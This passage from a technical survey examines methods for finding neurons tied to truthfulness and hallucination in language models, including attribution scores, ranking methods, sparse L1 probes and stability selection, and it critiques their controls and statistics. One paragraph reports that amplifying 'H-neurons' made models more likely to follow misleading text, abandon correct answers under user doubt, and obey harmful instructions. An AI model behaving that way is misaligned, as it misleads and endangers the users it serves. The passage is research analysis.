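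Let $f_c$ be the probability of the correct letter and $f_w$ the probability of the wrong one, adding upper and lower case together. To measure how much a neuron contributes to either probability, Li and colleagues used integrated gradients. If $n^{\text{in}}$ is the neuron's activation on the prompt and $n^{\text{base}}$ its activation on a baseline input, its attribution score is

$$\text{Attr}(n \mid f) = (n^{\text{in}} - n^{\text{base}})\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(n^{\text{base}} + \alpha\,(n^{\text{in}} - n^{\text{base}})\big)}{\partial n}\, d\alpha.$$

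The integral moves the neuron gradually from its baseline to its actual value and averages the slope of $f$ along the way. A sum over 20 steps approximates it:

$$\text{Attr}(n \mid f) \approx \frac{n^{\text{in}} - n^{\text{base}}}{20}\sum_{k=1}^{20} \frac{\partial f\big(n^{\text{base}} + \tfrac{k}{20}(n^{\text{in}} - n^{\text{base}})\big)}{\partial n}.$$

Suppose the neuron's value $n$ moves from 0 to 1, and the probability of the correct letter is $0.3 + 0.2n^2$, so the probability rises by 0.2. The slope at the end point is 0.4, so using that slope alone would give twice the actual rise. The 20-step sum gives 0.21.

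When only one neuron's activation changes, as in this formula, the integral equals $f(n^{\text{in}}) - f(n^{\text{base}})$, so the score is the change in probability from resetting that neuron to its baseline. Changing all the neurons in a layer together is faster, because one backward pass per step then gives every slope. The scores then add up to the layer's total effect, but each one only approximates the effect of resetting that neuron alone.

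Li and colleagues calculated this score for both letters and took the difference:

$$D(n) = \text{Attr}(n \mid f_c) - \text{Attr}(n \mid f_w).$$

A neuron that raises the correct letter's probability by 0.03 and lowers the wrong letter's by 0.02 has $D = 0.05$. The subtraction is meant to remove neurons that support both answers equally.

### From scores to a short list

Li and colleagues first dropped every question that the model answered incorrectly, reasoning that it probably lacked the relevant knowledge. For each remaining question, they found the highest value of $D$ among feed-forward neurons and the highest among attention neurons. A neuron was salient on that question if its value exceeded a set percentage of the maximum for its type. They kept neurons that were salient on at least 40% of the questions.

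Finally, Li and colleagues used a t-test to check that a neuron's mean $D$ was above zero, with a Bonferroni correction, which makes the test stricter when more neurons are tested. They selected neurons on one half of the data and tested them on the other, because selection favours neurons with high $D$ and testing them on the same questions would be circular.

Here is an invented example with three neurons, five correctly answered questions and a salience threshold of 20%.

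| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 | Question 5 | Share salient | Mean $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct letter | A | B | A | B | B | | |
| Highest $D$ of any neuron | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.20 | | |
| $D$ needed to be salient | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.04 | | |
| Neuron 1 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 60% | 0.044 |
| Neuron 2 | 0.08 | −0.07 | 0.09 | −0.08 | −0.07 | 40% | −0.010 |
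| Neuron 3 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 20% | 0.068 |

Neuron 3 has the highest mean, but nearly all of it comes from one question, so the neuron fails the share threshold. Neuron 2 promotes the letter "A" whatever the answers are, and it reaches 40% because "A" is correct on two of the five questions. If the second half of the data gave the same values, the t-test would accept neuron 1 with a p-value below 0.01 and reject neuron 2 because its mean is negative.

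### Suppressing the neurons in six models

For each model, Li and colleagues set the selected neurons to zero and ran TruthfulQA ten times, reshuffling the answers each time. As a control, they suppressed the same number of randomly chosen neurons.

| Model | Salience threshold | Neurons selected | Accuracy before | Random neurons suppressed | Selected neurons suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
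| Qwen2.5-3B | 1% | 35 | 65.7% | 65.9% | 58.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 20% | 114 | 55.6% | 55.5% | 49.9% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 10% | 655 | 50.8% | 51.4% | 49.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25% | 37 | 62.2% | 62.1% | 43.3% |
| Mistral-Nemo (12B) | 17% | 181 | 58.1% | 58.5% | 50.0% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 20% | 75 | 61.9% | 61.9% | 49.4% |

In Llama-3.1-8B, suppressing 37 selected neurons lowered accuracy by almost 19 points. Suppressing random neurons had almost no effect in any model. The effect of suppressing the selected neurons was fairly even across TruthfulQA's categories, though it was weaker on questions about which celebrity fits a description. Most of the selected neurons were in the middle layers, with a smaller group in later ones.

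Li and colleagues then tested the same neurons on two other datasets. For TriviaQA, a general-knowledge quiz, they had GPT-4.1 write a plausible false answer to each question, so chance accuracy is again 50%. MMLU has four-option exam questions in 57 subjects, so chance accuracy is 25%.

| Model | TriviaQA before | TriviaQA after | MMLU before | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 63.5% | 62.9% | 62.1% | 62.7% |
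| Llama-3.2-3B | 58.6% | 55.2% | 51.9% | 44.5% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 60.1% | 59.5% | 50.8% | 28.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.2% | 62.4% | 61.3% | 53.9% |
| Mistral-Nemo (12B) | 63.4% | 52.1% | 45.2% | 44.7% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 59.1% | 49.9% | 58.7% | 55.7% |

Accuracy fell in 11 of the 12 comparisons, though by less than one point in three of them. The exception was Qwen on MMLU, where accuracy rose slightly. The largest fall was for OLMo-2-7B on MMLU, although this model's score had barely changed on TruthfulQA. Li and colleagues do not report a random-neuron control for these two datasets.

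### Lost truthfulness, or lost ability to pick an option?

OLMo-2-7B's baseline accuracy on the TruthfulQA questions was already close to chance, which is 50%, so it had little room to fall. The low baseline also undermines the selection. If a model always replied "A", the correct-answer filter would keep exactly the questions on which "A" is correct. Any neuron that promotes "A" would then have a positive $D$ on all of them and pass both the share threshold and the t-test. A weaker preference for one letter would cause a milder version of the same problem, which may partly explain why OLMo-2-7B ended up with 655 neurons.

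Three other models ended within one point of 50%, which is what a model would score if it guessed or always gave the same letter. Llama-3.1-8B fell well below 50%, which is harder to explain this way. It may have started to prefer the misconceptions that TruthfulQA's wrong answers are designed to exploit, which would support Li and colleagues' interpretation. It may also have given more replies that were neither letter, which would have lowered its score if they were counted as wrong.

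The comparison with random neurons is less informative than it looks. Li and colleagues set the salience threshold by hand for each model, starting at 20% and adjusting it until suppression made a noticeable difference while the model could still follow instructions. They did no such tuning for the random neurons. They also tested accuracy on the dataset they had used to select the neurons, since the split into halves separated selection from testing only for the t-test. Finally, a high $D$ roughly means that resetting the neuron would hurt the correct answer, so selecting neurons this way nearly guarantees that suppressing them will lower accuracy. The drop in accuracy confirms that the attribution scores work, but not that the neurons represent truth.

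Random neurons are a weak control because most neurons have little effect on anything. Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, searched for the units whose removal does the most general damage. Setting four of them to zero in Llama-3.2-3B raised its perplexity on Wikipedia text from 13 to about 379,000, so it could no longer model language. Removing the neurons in *Truth Neurons* does far less damage. But removing a small set of neurons can clearly do much more damage than removing a random set, even if those neurons have nothing to do with truth. A better control would be neurons that affect the model's output just as strongly but were selected on a task unrelated to truth.

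The answer format raises a further problem, because to reply "B", a model has to judge which answer is right and then find its letter. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, separated these steps in Llama-3.2-3B, one of the six models above, and in Qwen3-8B. They trained a probe to find the correct option from the residual stream, then shuffled the letters without moving the answers. Just after the last option, the probe could still find the position of the correct answer but not its new letter. The letter became readable only close to the model's reply. Suppressing neurons could therefore disrupt how the model finds the letter without affecting its judgement of which answer is right.

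Subtracting the two attributions does not remove all neurons that deal with format. Suppose that without a certain neuron, the correct letter has probability 0.3 and the wrong one 0.2, with the other half spread over other words. With the neuron, the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4. The neuron only makes the model more likely to reply with a letter, yet $D = 0.3 - 0.2 = 0.1$. More generally, if the neuron raises the total probability of the two letters from $S_0$ to $S_1$ and the correct letter's share of it stays at $c$, then

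$$D = (S_1 - S_0)(2c - 1).$$

The filter keeps only questions on which the model gives the correct letter the higher probability, so $c$ is above one half and $D$ is always positive. A neuron that makes the model more confident in whichever answer it has already chosen would also pass.

Neurons like this may be common. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) found that feed-forward layers in an earlier OLMo 7B model raised the scores of all the option letters together, while attention heads favoured one letter over the others. Li and colleagues searched both kinds of layer.

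Wiegreffe and colleagues also devised a task that could help settle the question. A typical item is "Corn is yellow. What color is corn?", followed by four colours labelled with letters. All their models, including Llama-3.1-8B, could answer perfectly in words, so any mistake in answering by letter must come from picking the option. If Llama-3.1-8B could still do this task with the 37 neurons suppressed, that would count against the option-picking explanation. Li and colleagues do not report a test of this kind, or one in which the model answers in its own words.

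Neither explanation fully fits the transfer results. Mistral-Nemo lost 11 points on TriviaQA but less than one point on MMLU. Both tests require a letter as the answer, so it seems unlikely that the model lost a general ability to pick options. OLMo-2-7B fell almost to chance on MMLU, which looks more like lost option-picking or broader damage. The selected neurons affect how models answer lettered questions, but the reason may differ between models.

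The filter and the share threshold also depend on the reference labels, and a later section works out what flipped labels do to both.

### Ranking answers by an internal quantity

Two other methods avoid letters. They append each candidate answer to the question, run the model once per answer, and compare an internal quantity at the last token. They use a small set of labelled questions to find which parts of the model tend to rank the correct answer first. Neither method fits weights, unlike the sparse probes in the next section.

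*NoVo* (Ho, Liang and colleagues, 2025) selected attention heads using the norm, or length, of the vector that each head produces at the last token. For each head, it measured how often the correct answer had the largest norm across 30 labelled questions and how often it had the smallest, then kept the more accurate rule. It selected the heads whose accuracy reached the 85th percentile. On a new question, each selected head votes for one answer and the majority wins.

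With Mistral-7B-Instruct, this vote was 78.1% accurate on the original multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, compared with 69.8% for the best single head and 53.9% for choosing the answer to which the model gave the highest probability. The 30 questions came from a school science dataset. Over 200 random draws of 30 questions, accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.7 points.

However, the method was sensitive to punctuation. Removing the final full stop lowered accuracy by 25 points on TruthfulQA and 35 on QASC, another science dataset, but made no difference on three others. Many of the selected heads attend mainly to the last few tokens, and Ho and colleagues suggest that these heads respond to a statement being complete.

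Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Training-free Truthfulness Detection via Sparse MLP Value Vectors*, applied the same idea to individual feed-forward neurons. Their method, TruthV, starts from the fact that the output of a feed-forward layer is a weighted sum,

$$m = \sum_i k_i v_i,$$

where $k_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$ and $v_i$, its value vector, is what the neuron adds to the residual stream. The value vectors are fixed, so only the activations vary with the text. If $k_{i,q,j}$ is the activation of neuron $i$ on answer $j$ to question $q$, and $l_q$ is the correct answer, the neuron's accuracy over a set of $Q$ questions is

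$$\text{acc}_i = \frac{1}{Q}\sum_{q=1}^{Q} \mathbf{1}\Big[\arg\max_j k_{i,q,j} = l_q\Big].$$

A second version uses the lowest activation instead of the highest. Both versions take a vote among the best 0.1% of neurons. The table gives results for the highest-activation version, with 30 labelled questions per dataset.

| Model | TruthfulQA, NoVo | TruthfulQA, TruthV | Ten datasets, NoVo | Ten datasets, TruthV |
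|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 63.2% | 69.4% | 61.7% | 70.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 58.0% | 60.7% | 52.3% | 58.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 68.7% | 67.3% | 63.3% | 70.3% |
| Llama-2-7B | 70.0% | 70.1% | 57.8% | 66.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 58.6% | 68.1% | 60.4% | 70.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 78.1% | 79.7% | 71.9% | 78.4% |
| Llama-2-13B | 76.6% | 70.4% | 62.8% | 70.2% |

TruthV has a higher average than NoVo in all seven models, but NoVo does better on TruthfulQA itself in two of them. Several of the other datasets are not really about truth. SWAG and HellaSwag, for instance, test whether a model can pick the most plausible continuation of a scene.

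Thirty questions are very few for choosing among so many neurons. Llama-2-7B has about 352,000 feed-forward neurons, of which about 350 are selected to vote. If every neuron's answers were random picks between two options, around 250 neurons would still get at least 24 of the 30 right. Voting reduces the damage, since neurons selected by chance tend to scatter their votes on new questions while useful ones tend to agree. More labelled data still helps some models a lot. Using the whole QASC training set instead of 30 questions raised accuracy from 50.1% to 71.6% for Llama-3.2-3B, but only from 74.0% to 74.7% for Gemma-2-2B. These gains slightly overstate the benefit of more data, because Liu and colleagues also chose the best number of voters for each dataset when they used the full training set.

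They also replaced every noun with a placeholder to test whether the neurons respond to the content of the answers or only to their style. In Gemma-2-2B, average accuracy fell from 70.3% to 43.6% (chance is 29.1%), so most of the signal depends on content. On TruthfulQA, however, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 55.1% (chance is 25%), so about two-thirds of the advantage over guessing remained. Together with the results from the decision tree that isn't given the question, this suggests that phrasing accounts for a good part of high scores on the original TruthfulQA answers.

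### Why a ranking can work when a threshold fails

Liu and colleagues looked closely at the most accurate neuron on PIQA, a set of practical questions with two answers each. When they pooled all the questions, the neuron's activations for correct and incorrect answers overlapped heavily, so no single cut-off could separate them. Within a question, the correct answer usually had the higher activation. Each question shifts the activations for both of its answers up or down, and this shift can be much larger than the difference between the answers. Take three invented questions:

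| Question | Activation, correct answer | Activation, incorrect answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 5.0 | 4.6 |

Choosing the answer with the higher activation gets all three questions right. But any single cut-off for "true" misclassifies at least two of the six answers, and the AUROC over all six is only 0.67.

We can write the activations for the correct and incorrect answers to question $q$ as

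$$k_{q,\text{correct}} = c_q + \tfrac{\delta}{2} + \varepsilon, \qquad k_{q,\text{incorrect}} = c_q - \tfrac{\delta}{2} + \varepsilon',$$

where $c_q$ is the shift caused by the question, $\delta$ is the effect of correctness, and $\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon'$ are independent noise. Comparing the two answers cancels $c_q$. If the shifts and the noise are normally distributed with standard deviations $s$ and $\sigma$, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, then

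$$\text{ranking accuracy} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right), \qquad \text{threshold accuracy} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta}{2\sqrt{s^2+\sigma^2}}\right).$$

With $\delta = 1$, $\sigma = 0.5$ and $s = 3$, ranking is 92% accurate, while the best threshold is only 57% accurate. Bürger and colleagues addressed a similar problem by subtracting each topic's mean before applying a linear probe. This removes only what the statements on a topic share, whereas ranking also removes what is specific to a single question.

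The drawback of ranking answers is that it requires at least two of them. TruthV cannot judge the statement "The city of Surat is located in India" on its own, because there is no competing answer. For HaluEval, a benchmark of hallucinated answers, dialogues and summaries, Liu and colleagues added "Yes" or "No" after each text and compared the neurons' activations for the two words. With Llama-3.2-3B, this was 93.9% accurate on answers to questions but only 59.1% on summaries. It also makes the result depend on how the model processes the words "Yes" and "No", which brings back some of the uncertainty about answer format. When there are several real candidates, the method always selects one, even if all of them are false.

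## Selecting neurons with a sparse probe

Unlike the ranking methods, a sparse probe can classify a single answer. It is a linear probe fitted to many neurons at once, often every feed-forward neuron in the model, with a penalty that sets nearly all the weights to zero. The selected neurons are those with nonzero weights.

### Why the penalty produces zeros

The logistic regression described earlier adds the penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ to its average loss $L(\theta)$. A sparse probe uses the L1 penalty instead, which adds up the absolute values of the weights:

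$$L(\theta) + \lambda \sum_j |\theta_j|.$$

The two penalties differ most for small weights. The slope of the L2 penalty is $\lambda\theta_j$, which vanishes as the weight approaches zero, so a tiny weight costs almost nothing. The slope of the L1 penalty is $\lambda$ however small the weight is. A weight therefore stays at exactly zero unless moving it would reduce the loss at a rate above $\lambda$. Let $x_{ij}$ be the value of neuron $j$ on example $i$, $y_i$ the label, and $p_i$ the probability that the probe gives to label 1. The weight stays at zero when

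$$\left|\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i - p_i)\,x_{ij}\right| \le \lambda.$$

The difference $y_i - p_i$ is the probe's error on example $i$. A neuron gets a nonzero weight only if its values correlate strongly enough with the errors that remain when the probe uses only the other neurons. Raising $\lambda$ reduces the number of neurons with nonzero weights.

This works badly when neurons duplicate each other. Suppose neuron 2 always has the same value as neuron 1, but 1% larger, and the best score is twice the value of neuron 1. Many pairs of weights give exactly this score:

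| Weight on neuron 1 | Weight on neuron 2 | Sum of absolute values (L1) | Sum of squares (L2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.99 | 1.98 |
| 0 | 1.98 | 1.98 | 3.92 |

The L2 penalty is lowest when the neurons share the weight almost equally, while the L1 penalty is lowest when neuron 2 gets all of it. If neuron 1 were instead the larger one by 1%, it would get all the weight. Rescaling the neurons to the same variance doesn't solve the problem, because chance differences in the sample then determine which one gets the weight.

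Faletto and Bien (2022), in *Cluster Stability Selection*, prove a version of this for the lasso, which is linear regression with an L1 penalty. In their setting, two features are equally good, slightly noisy copies of a hidden variable, and a third feature carries a separate, weaker signal. With enough data, the lasso almost always selects one of the copies first and the weaker feature second, and the two copies are about equally likely to be selected. So a neuron with zero weight may still be informative, because the probe may have selected a near-duplicate instead.

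### H-Neurons

The best-known use of a sparse probe for this purpose is *H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which looked for neurons that predict hallucination. Gao et al. sampled ten answers from the model for each TriviaQA question. They kept 1,000 questions that the model answered correctly all ten times and 1,000 that it answered incorrectly all ten times without ever declining to answer. This removes questions that the model sometimes gets right by luck.

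They then measured how much each neuron contributes to the output of its layer. In the notation of the previous section, the layer's output at token $t$ is $m_t = \sum_j k_{j,t} v_j$, and the measure, called CETT, is

$$\text{CETT}_{j,t} = \frac{|k_{j,t}|\,\lVert v_j \rVert}{\lVert m_t \rVert}.$$

If a neuron adds a vector of length 0.3 to an output of length 15, its CETT is 0.02. Because of the absolute value, adding $v_j$ counts the same as subtracting it.

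GPT-4o marked the answer tokens in each response, such as the name in "The answer is Paris". Gao and colleagues averaged each neuron's CETT over these tokens and, separately, over the rest of the response, so each response supplied two training examples. They labeled an example 1 if it came from the answer tokens of an incorrect response, and 0 otherwise. A neuron that is active whenever the model states a fact, or throughout a bad response, is therefore of little use to the probe. The H-neurons are those with positive weights, so a larger contribution from one of them raises the probe's estimated probability that the answer is wrong.

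The table compares probes on the selected neurons with probes on the same number of randomly chosen neurons. The test sets contain equal numbers of correct and hallucinated responses, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. BioASQ is a set of biomedical questions, and the last column uses questions about things that don't exist, such as a made-up medicine.

| Model | Selected per 100,000 neurons | TriviaQA, selected / random | BioASQ, selected / random | Invented things, selected / random |
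|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 35 | 78.4% / 61.7% | 75.5% / 59.4% | 91.1% / 80.9% |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 1 | 81.0% / 61.1% | 69.5% / 52.8% | 86.6% / 57.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 10 | 76.9% / 62.0% | 71.0% / 56.0% | 71.9% / 56.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 18 | 83.6% / 65.2% | 72.0% / 61.8% | 95.9% / 58.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | 70.1% / 56.1% | 66.0% / 52.9% | 43.1% / 50.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1 | 82.7% / 68.4% | 74.3% / 66.9% | 96.7% / 69.6% |

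The lists are very short. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, has about 459,000 feed-forward neurons, so its list has around nine. The selected neurons beat random ones in every case except Llama-3.1-8B on the invented things, where they do worse than guessing.

The number of neurons a probe selects depends on $\lambda$, so it isn't a reliable measure of how many neurons carry the signal. Gao and colleagues chose $\lambda$ to maximise the sum of the probe's accuracy and the model's TriviaQA score with the selected neurons set to zero, which discourages selecting many neurons. With other settings and data, the same kind of penalty can keep far more. In *Readable but Not Controllable*, Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026) fitted an L1 probe to a single layer of each of four models answering medical questions, and the probes kept between 1,619 and 3,806 neurons, or 15% to 27% of the layer.

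Gao and colleagues also multiplied the activations of the H-neurons by factors from 0 to 3 and measured how often the model accepted a false premise, followed misleading text in the prompt, gave up a correct answer when the user doubted it, or obeyed a harmful instruction. All four generally became more common as the factor rose. The average slope was about 3.0 for the three smaller models and 2.4 for the larger ones. If these are percentage points per unit, going from 0 to 3 adds roughly nine and seven points, respectively. The rise was not always steady. In Gemma-3-4B, for example, the model gave in to the user's doubts more often at first and then less often. They did not test whether changing the activations affected the rate of factual errors on ordinary questions.

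Gao and colleagues conclude that the neurons promote "over-compliance", a tendency to satisfy the request even when doing so is untruthful or unsafe, and that hallucinating is one form of it. This is plausible, but they don't report the same scaling for random neurons, so we can't tell how much of the change is specific to the H-neurons.

### Five diagnostics

In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) repeated the procedure on Gemma 3 4B and its medical counterpart, MedGemma 4B. They fitted separate probes for TriviaQA, BioASQ and NQ-Open (a set of general questions from the web). They checked answers by string matching and counted explicit refusals as incorrect, so their probes might partly detect refusals.

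Cavus and colleagues replicated the detection result with probes that each used between two and nine of the model's 348,160 neurons. The AUROC for Gemma was 0.81 on TriviaQA, 0.97 on BioASQ and 0.63 on NQ-Open, and MedGemma scored slightly lower on all three. Their margins can't be compared with the original ones, although they describe theirs as larger on TriviaQA and BioASQ. They measured how far AUROC exceeded 0.5, whereas the original margins are how far accuracy exceeded that of random neurons.

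They then asked whether the model represents hallucination specifically in the selected neurons. Three of their five diagnostics use the probe and its training data. The results are for Gemma and use a second TriviaQA run that selected ten neurons instead of nine.

| | TriviaQA | BioASQ | NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons selected | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Of these, strongly correlated with an unselected neuron | 7 | 8 | 4 |
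| Average overlap between refits (Jaccard) | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| Of these, also among the top neurons of an L2 probe | 1 | 2 | 0 |

For each selected neuron, Cavus and colleagues looked for unselected features whose correlation with it was above 0.7 or below −0.7. They treat it as a warning sign if more than about 30% of the selected neurons have such a correlation, and here 19 of 22 did. When features are this strongly correlated, an L1 penalty chooses among them almost arbitrarily.

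To test the stability of the selection, they refitted the probe on five resampled versions of the training data and compared the lists of selected neurons using the Jaccard index, which is the number of neurons that two lists share divided by the number that appear in either. All three averages fell below the suggested minimum of 0.7. In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) refitted their probes on five other models with different random seeds and got a similar average of 0.47, which means that two lists of ten neurons would share six or seven.

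*Agreement with an L2 probe.* Few of the selected neurons also had large weights under an L2 penalty, although the suggested minimum overlap is half. Duplicate neurons can cause this. If an L2 probe splits a total weight of 2 equally among five identical neurons, each gets 0.4 and ranks below an unrelated neuron with a weight of 0.5. The L1 probe would give the whole weight to one of the five. The low overlap is therefore further evidence of duplication and doesn't mean that either probe is wrong.

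Suppressing nine selected neurons in Gemma, by setting them to zero, lowered accuracy on TriviaQA from 49.6% to 47.2%. Suppressing random neurons from the same layers gave 48.2%. In MedGemma, suppressing seven selected neurons lowered accuracy on BioASQ from 48.6% to 47.7%, while suppressing random neurons gave 50.4%. Both drops are statistically significant, and Cavus and colleagues conclude that the neurons have a causal effect as a group.

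The effect is small, though, and the significance test compares the model with these neurons suppressed to the unchanged model, not to the random control. The direction of the effect is also surprising, because suppressing these neurons should make the answers more accurate if they cause hallucinations. One possible reason is that Cavus and colleagues kept every neuron with a nonzero weight, so some of the neurons may be associated with correct answers.

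*Overlap between question sets.* No neuron appeared on all three of Gemma's lists. The TriviaQA and BioASQ lists shared four neurons, far more than expected by chance. The TriviaQA and NQ-Open lists shared one, and the BioASQ and NQ-Open lists shared none. Neuron 4146 in layer 16 was on Gemma's lists for TriviaQA and BioASQ and on MedGemma's list for BioASQ, which makes it a good candidate for closer study.

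Two probes can select completely different neurons that carry the same information, since each fit may choose different members of the same correlated group. Different lists therefore don't necessarily mean that the model represents hallucination differently for each kind of question. The probes do transfer to some extent. The one trained on NQ-Open reached an AUROC of 0.81 on BioASQ, though it shares no neurons with the BioASQ probe. Vaddi and Vaddi tested a wider range of tasks, including legal questions and finding vulnerabilities in code, and found that AUROC fell from 0.78 within a domain to 0.56 across domains.

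The 2026 results therefore support using H-neurons as a detector, but they do not support the claim that no other set of neurons would work. Showing that is much harder than finding a short list of neurons that predicts errors well.

### Keeping the neurons that recur

If one fit gives a partly arbitrary list, we can fit the probe many times and keep only the neurons that keep coming back. Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008) introduced this method as stability selection. If $S_b$ is the set of neurons selected in refit $b$ out of $B$, the selection frequency of neuron $j$ is

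$$\hat{\Pi}_j = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\mathbf{1}[\,j \in S_b\,].$$

Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) applied this method to invented references in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*. They asked Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct for papers on computer science topics and checked each title, author list, year, venue and DOI (a paper's permanent identifier) against a database, searching the web when a case was unclear. They then fitted a separate probe for each field to the CETT values of all 1,769,472 neurons. Each probe used an elastic net penalty, which combines L1 with a little L2 so that correlated neurons can share some of the weight.

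They refitted each probe on 20 resamples, each half the size of the training data, and kept the neurons that had a positive weight and were selected in more than 60% of the refits. The number of neurons kept ranged from 30 for the DOI to 224 for the title.

In stability selection, this frequency is the share of refits in which the probe selects a neuron, whereas *Truth Neurons* required a neuron to be salient on at least 40% of the questions. A neuron that is active on only a tenth of the wrong answers, but never on a right one, could be selected in all 20 refits and still fall short of the 40% threshold. A neuron that is salient on 80% of questions would meet the threshold, but an L1 probe may select it in only half the refits if it has a near-duplicate.

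Faletto and Bien call this problem vote splitting. In their two-copy setting, the selection frequency of each copy approaches one half, while that of the weaker feature approaches 1. Suppose each of 20 refits independently selects one of the two copies with equal probability. A copy needs at least 13 selections to exceed 60%, and there is a 74% chance that neither copy reaches 13. Stability selection would then usually drop the better signal and keep the weaker one. To fix this, Faletto and Bien first group correlated features, then count how often a refit selects any member of the group. The L2 part of the elastic net also reduces vote splitting, but it may not remove it.

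Chen and colleagues checked for chance findings in two ways. Meinshausen and Bühlmann's theory gives an upper limit on the expected number of irrelevant neurons that pass the threshold,

$$E[V] \le \frac{q^2}{(2\pi - 1)\,p},$$

where $q$ is the average number of neurons selected per refit, $\pi$ is the threshold and $p$ is the total number of neurons. With $\pi = 0.6$ and 1.77 million neurons, the limit is below 1 as long as each refit selects fewer than about 595. However, the original theorem assumes that irrelevant features are statistically interchangeable, which seems doubtful for neurons in different layers.

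The second check doesn't need this assumption. Chen and colleagues shuffled the labels and repeated the whole procedure to see how often neurons would pass by chance, and none did. This is good evidence that the selected neurons are associated with the real labels, although it doesn't explain why.

Finally, they changed the selected neurons while the model wrote new references. The table shows how often each field was correct when they changed the neurons for that field.

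| Field | Neurons | Unchanged | Selected neurons set to 0 | Random neurons set to 0 | Selected neurons multiplied by 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 224 | 76.3% | 82.8% | 59.9% | 4.7% |
| Authors | 78 | 17.5% | 23.7% | 15.3% | 8.5% |
| Year | 129 | 48.5% | 46.5% | 40.8% | 27.7% |
| Venue | 51 | 41.2% | 35.1% | 35.2% | 31.6% |
| DOI | 30 | 54.6% | 55.2% | 49.1% | 38.1% |

Suppression clearly improved accuracy for titles and authors but lowered it for years and venues. Each condition covers only about 100 references, so the improvement for titles amounts to six or seven references. Multiplying by four lowered accuracy in every field, but this change had no random control. For the title neurons, it also reduced accuracy in every other field to below 11%, which looks like general damage to the model.

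### When selection beats random neurons

Derogar Odolou, Nazari and Salehi (2026) tested how much it matters which neurons a probe gets. Their method, NeuroActiSep, has no L1 penalty. It scores each neuron separately, at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written any of its answer. For each neuron they take the activation $z$ minus the value $u$ that enters its nonlinear function, average this difference over hallucinated and over truthful examples, and calculate

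$$R_j = \left|\,\overline{(z_j-u_j)}_{\text{hallucinated}} - \overline{(z_j-u_j)}_{\text{truthful}}\right| \lVert v_j\rVert.$$

They ranked the neurons of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 8,000 factual prompts, then trained linear probes on the top neurons. With several thousand neurons, the selected neurons did no better than random ones. On the same kind of prompts, the AUROC in the three models was 0.825, 0.738 and 0.753 for the selected neurons, and 0.829, 0.753 and 0.768 for the random ones.

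The next experiment compared sets of the top 4 to 256 neurons with random neurons drawn from the same layers in the same numbers. Later layers tend to be more informative, so without this control a ranking could do better merely by favoring those layers. On TriviaQA, the selected neurons beat the random average at every size in all three models, with the largest advantage for the smallest sets. On TruthfulQA, they beat it with up to 64 neurons in Mistral and up to 128 in Llama, but at no size in Qwen.

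A simple model shows why random neurons catch up. Suppose every neuron carries the same imperfect signal about whether the answer will be right, plus noise of its own with variance $\sigma^2$. In units of the signal's own standard deviation, right and wrong answers differ by $D$. Averaging $k$ neurons cancels most of their separate noise, but not the errors in the shared signal, and gives

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{D}{\sqrt{2\,(1+\sigma^2/k)}}\right).$$

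Take $D = 1.2$, with $\sigma^2 = 10$ for selected neurons and $100$ for random ones:

| Number of neurons | Selected | Random |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| 32 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| 256 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| 4,096 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Random sets of neurons can even do slightly better than top-ranked ones, perhaps because scoring neurons one at a time ranks near-duplicates next to each other, and these add little new information. The comparison in *H-Neurons* used between a handful and a few hundred neurons, mostly in the range where selection helps most.

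Vankadaru and colleagues found the same pattern in their medical models. Selected neurons outperformed random sets mainly when there were fewer than about 50 neurons, and random sets caught up by about 300. They also ranked neurons by two measures, CETT and a simpler activation value, which gave almost equal AUROC, but the two top-50 lists shared only one to four neurons.

They then tried to reduce hallucinations by changing the activations of the selected neurons. In 16 combinations of model and dataset, this never did significantly better than the controls, although some datasets contained too few hallucinations for a reliable test. Changing the selected neurons shifted the model's output by 0.012 on average, compared with 0.008 for random neurons, and the confidence interval for the difference includes zero.

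## How well truth directions transfer when the labels are right

A probe can do badly on new statements even when every training label is correct. Changing the model, layer, prompt or test set can move its AUROC from nearly 1 to chance or below. To measure the damage from label errors, we therefore need to compare two probes that share all four and differ only in their training labels.

### Negation and depth

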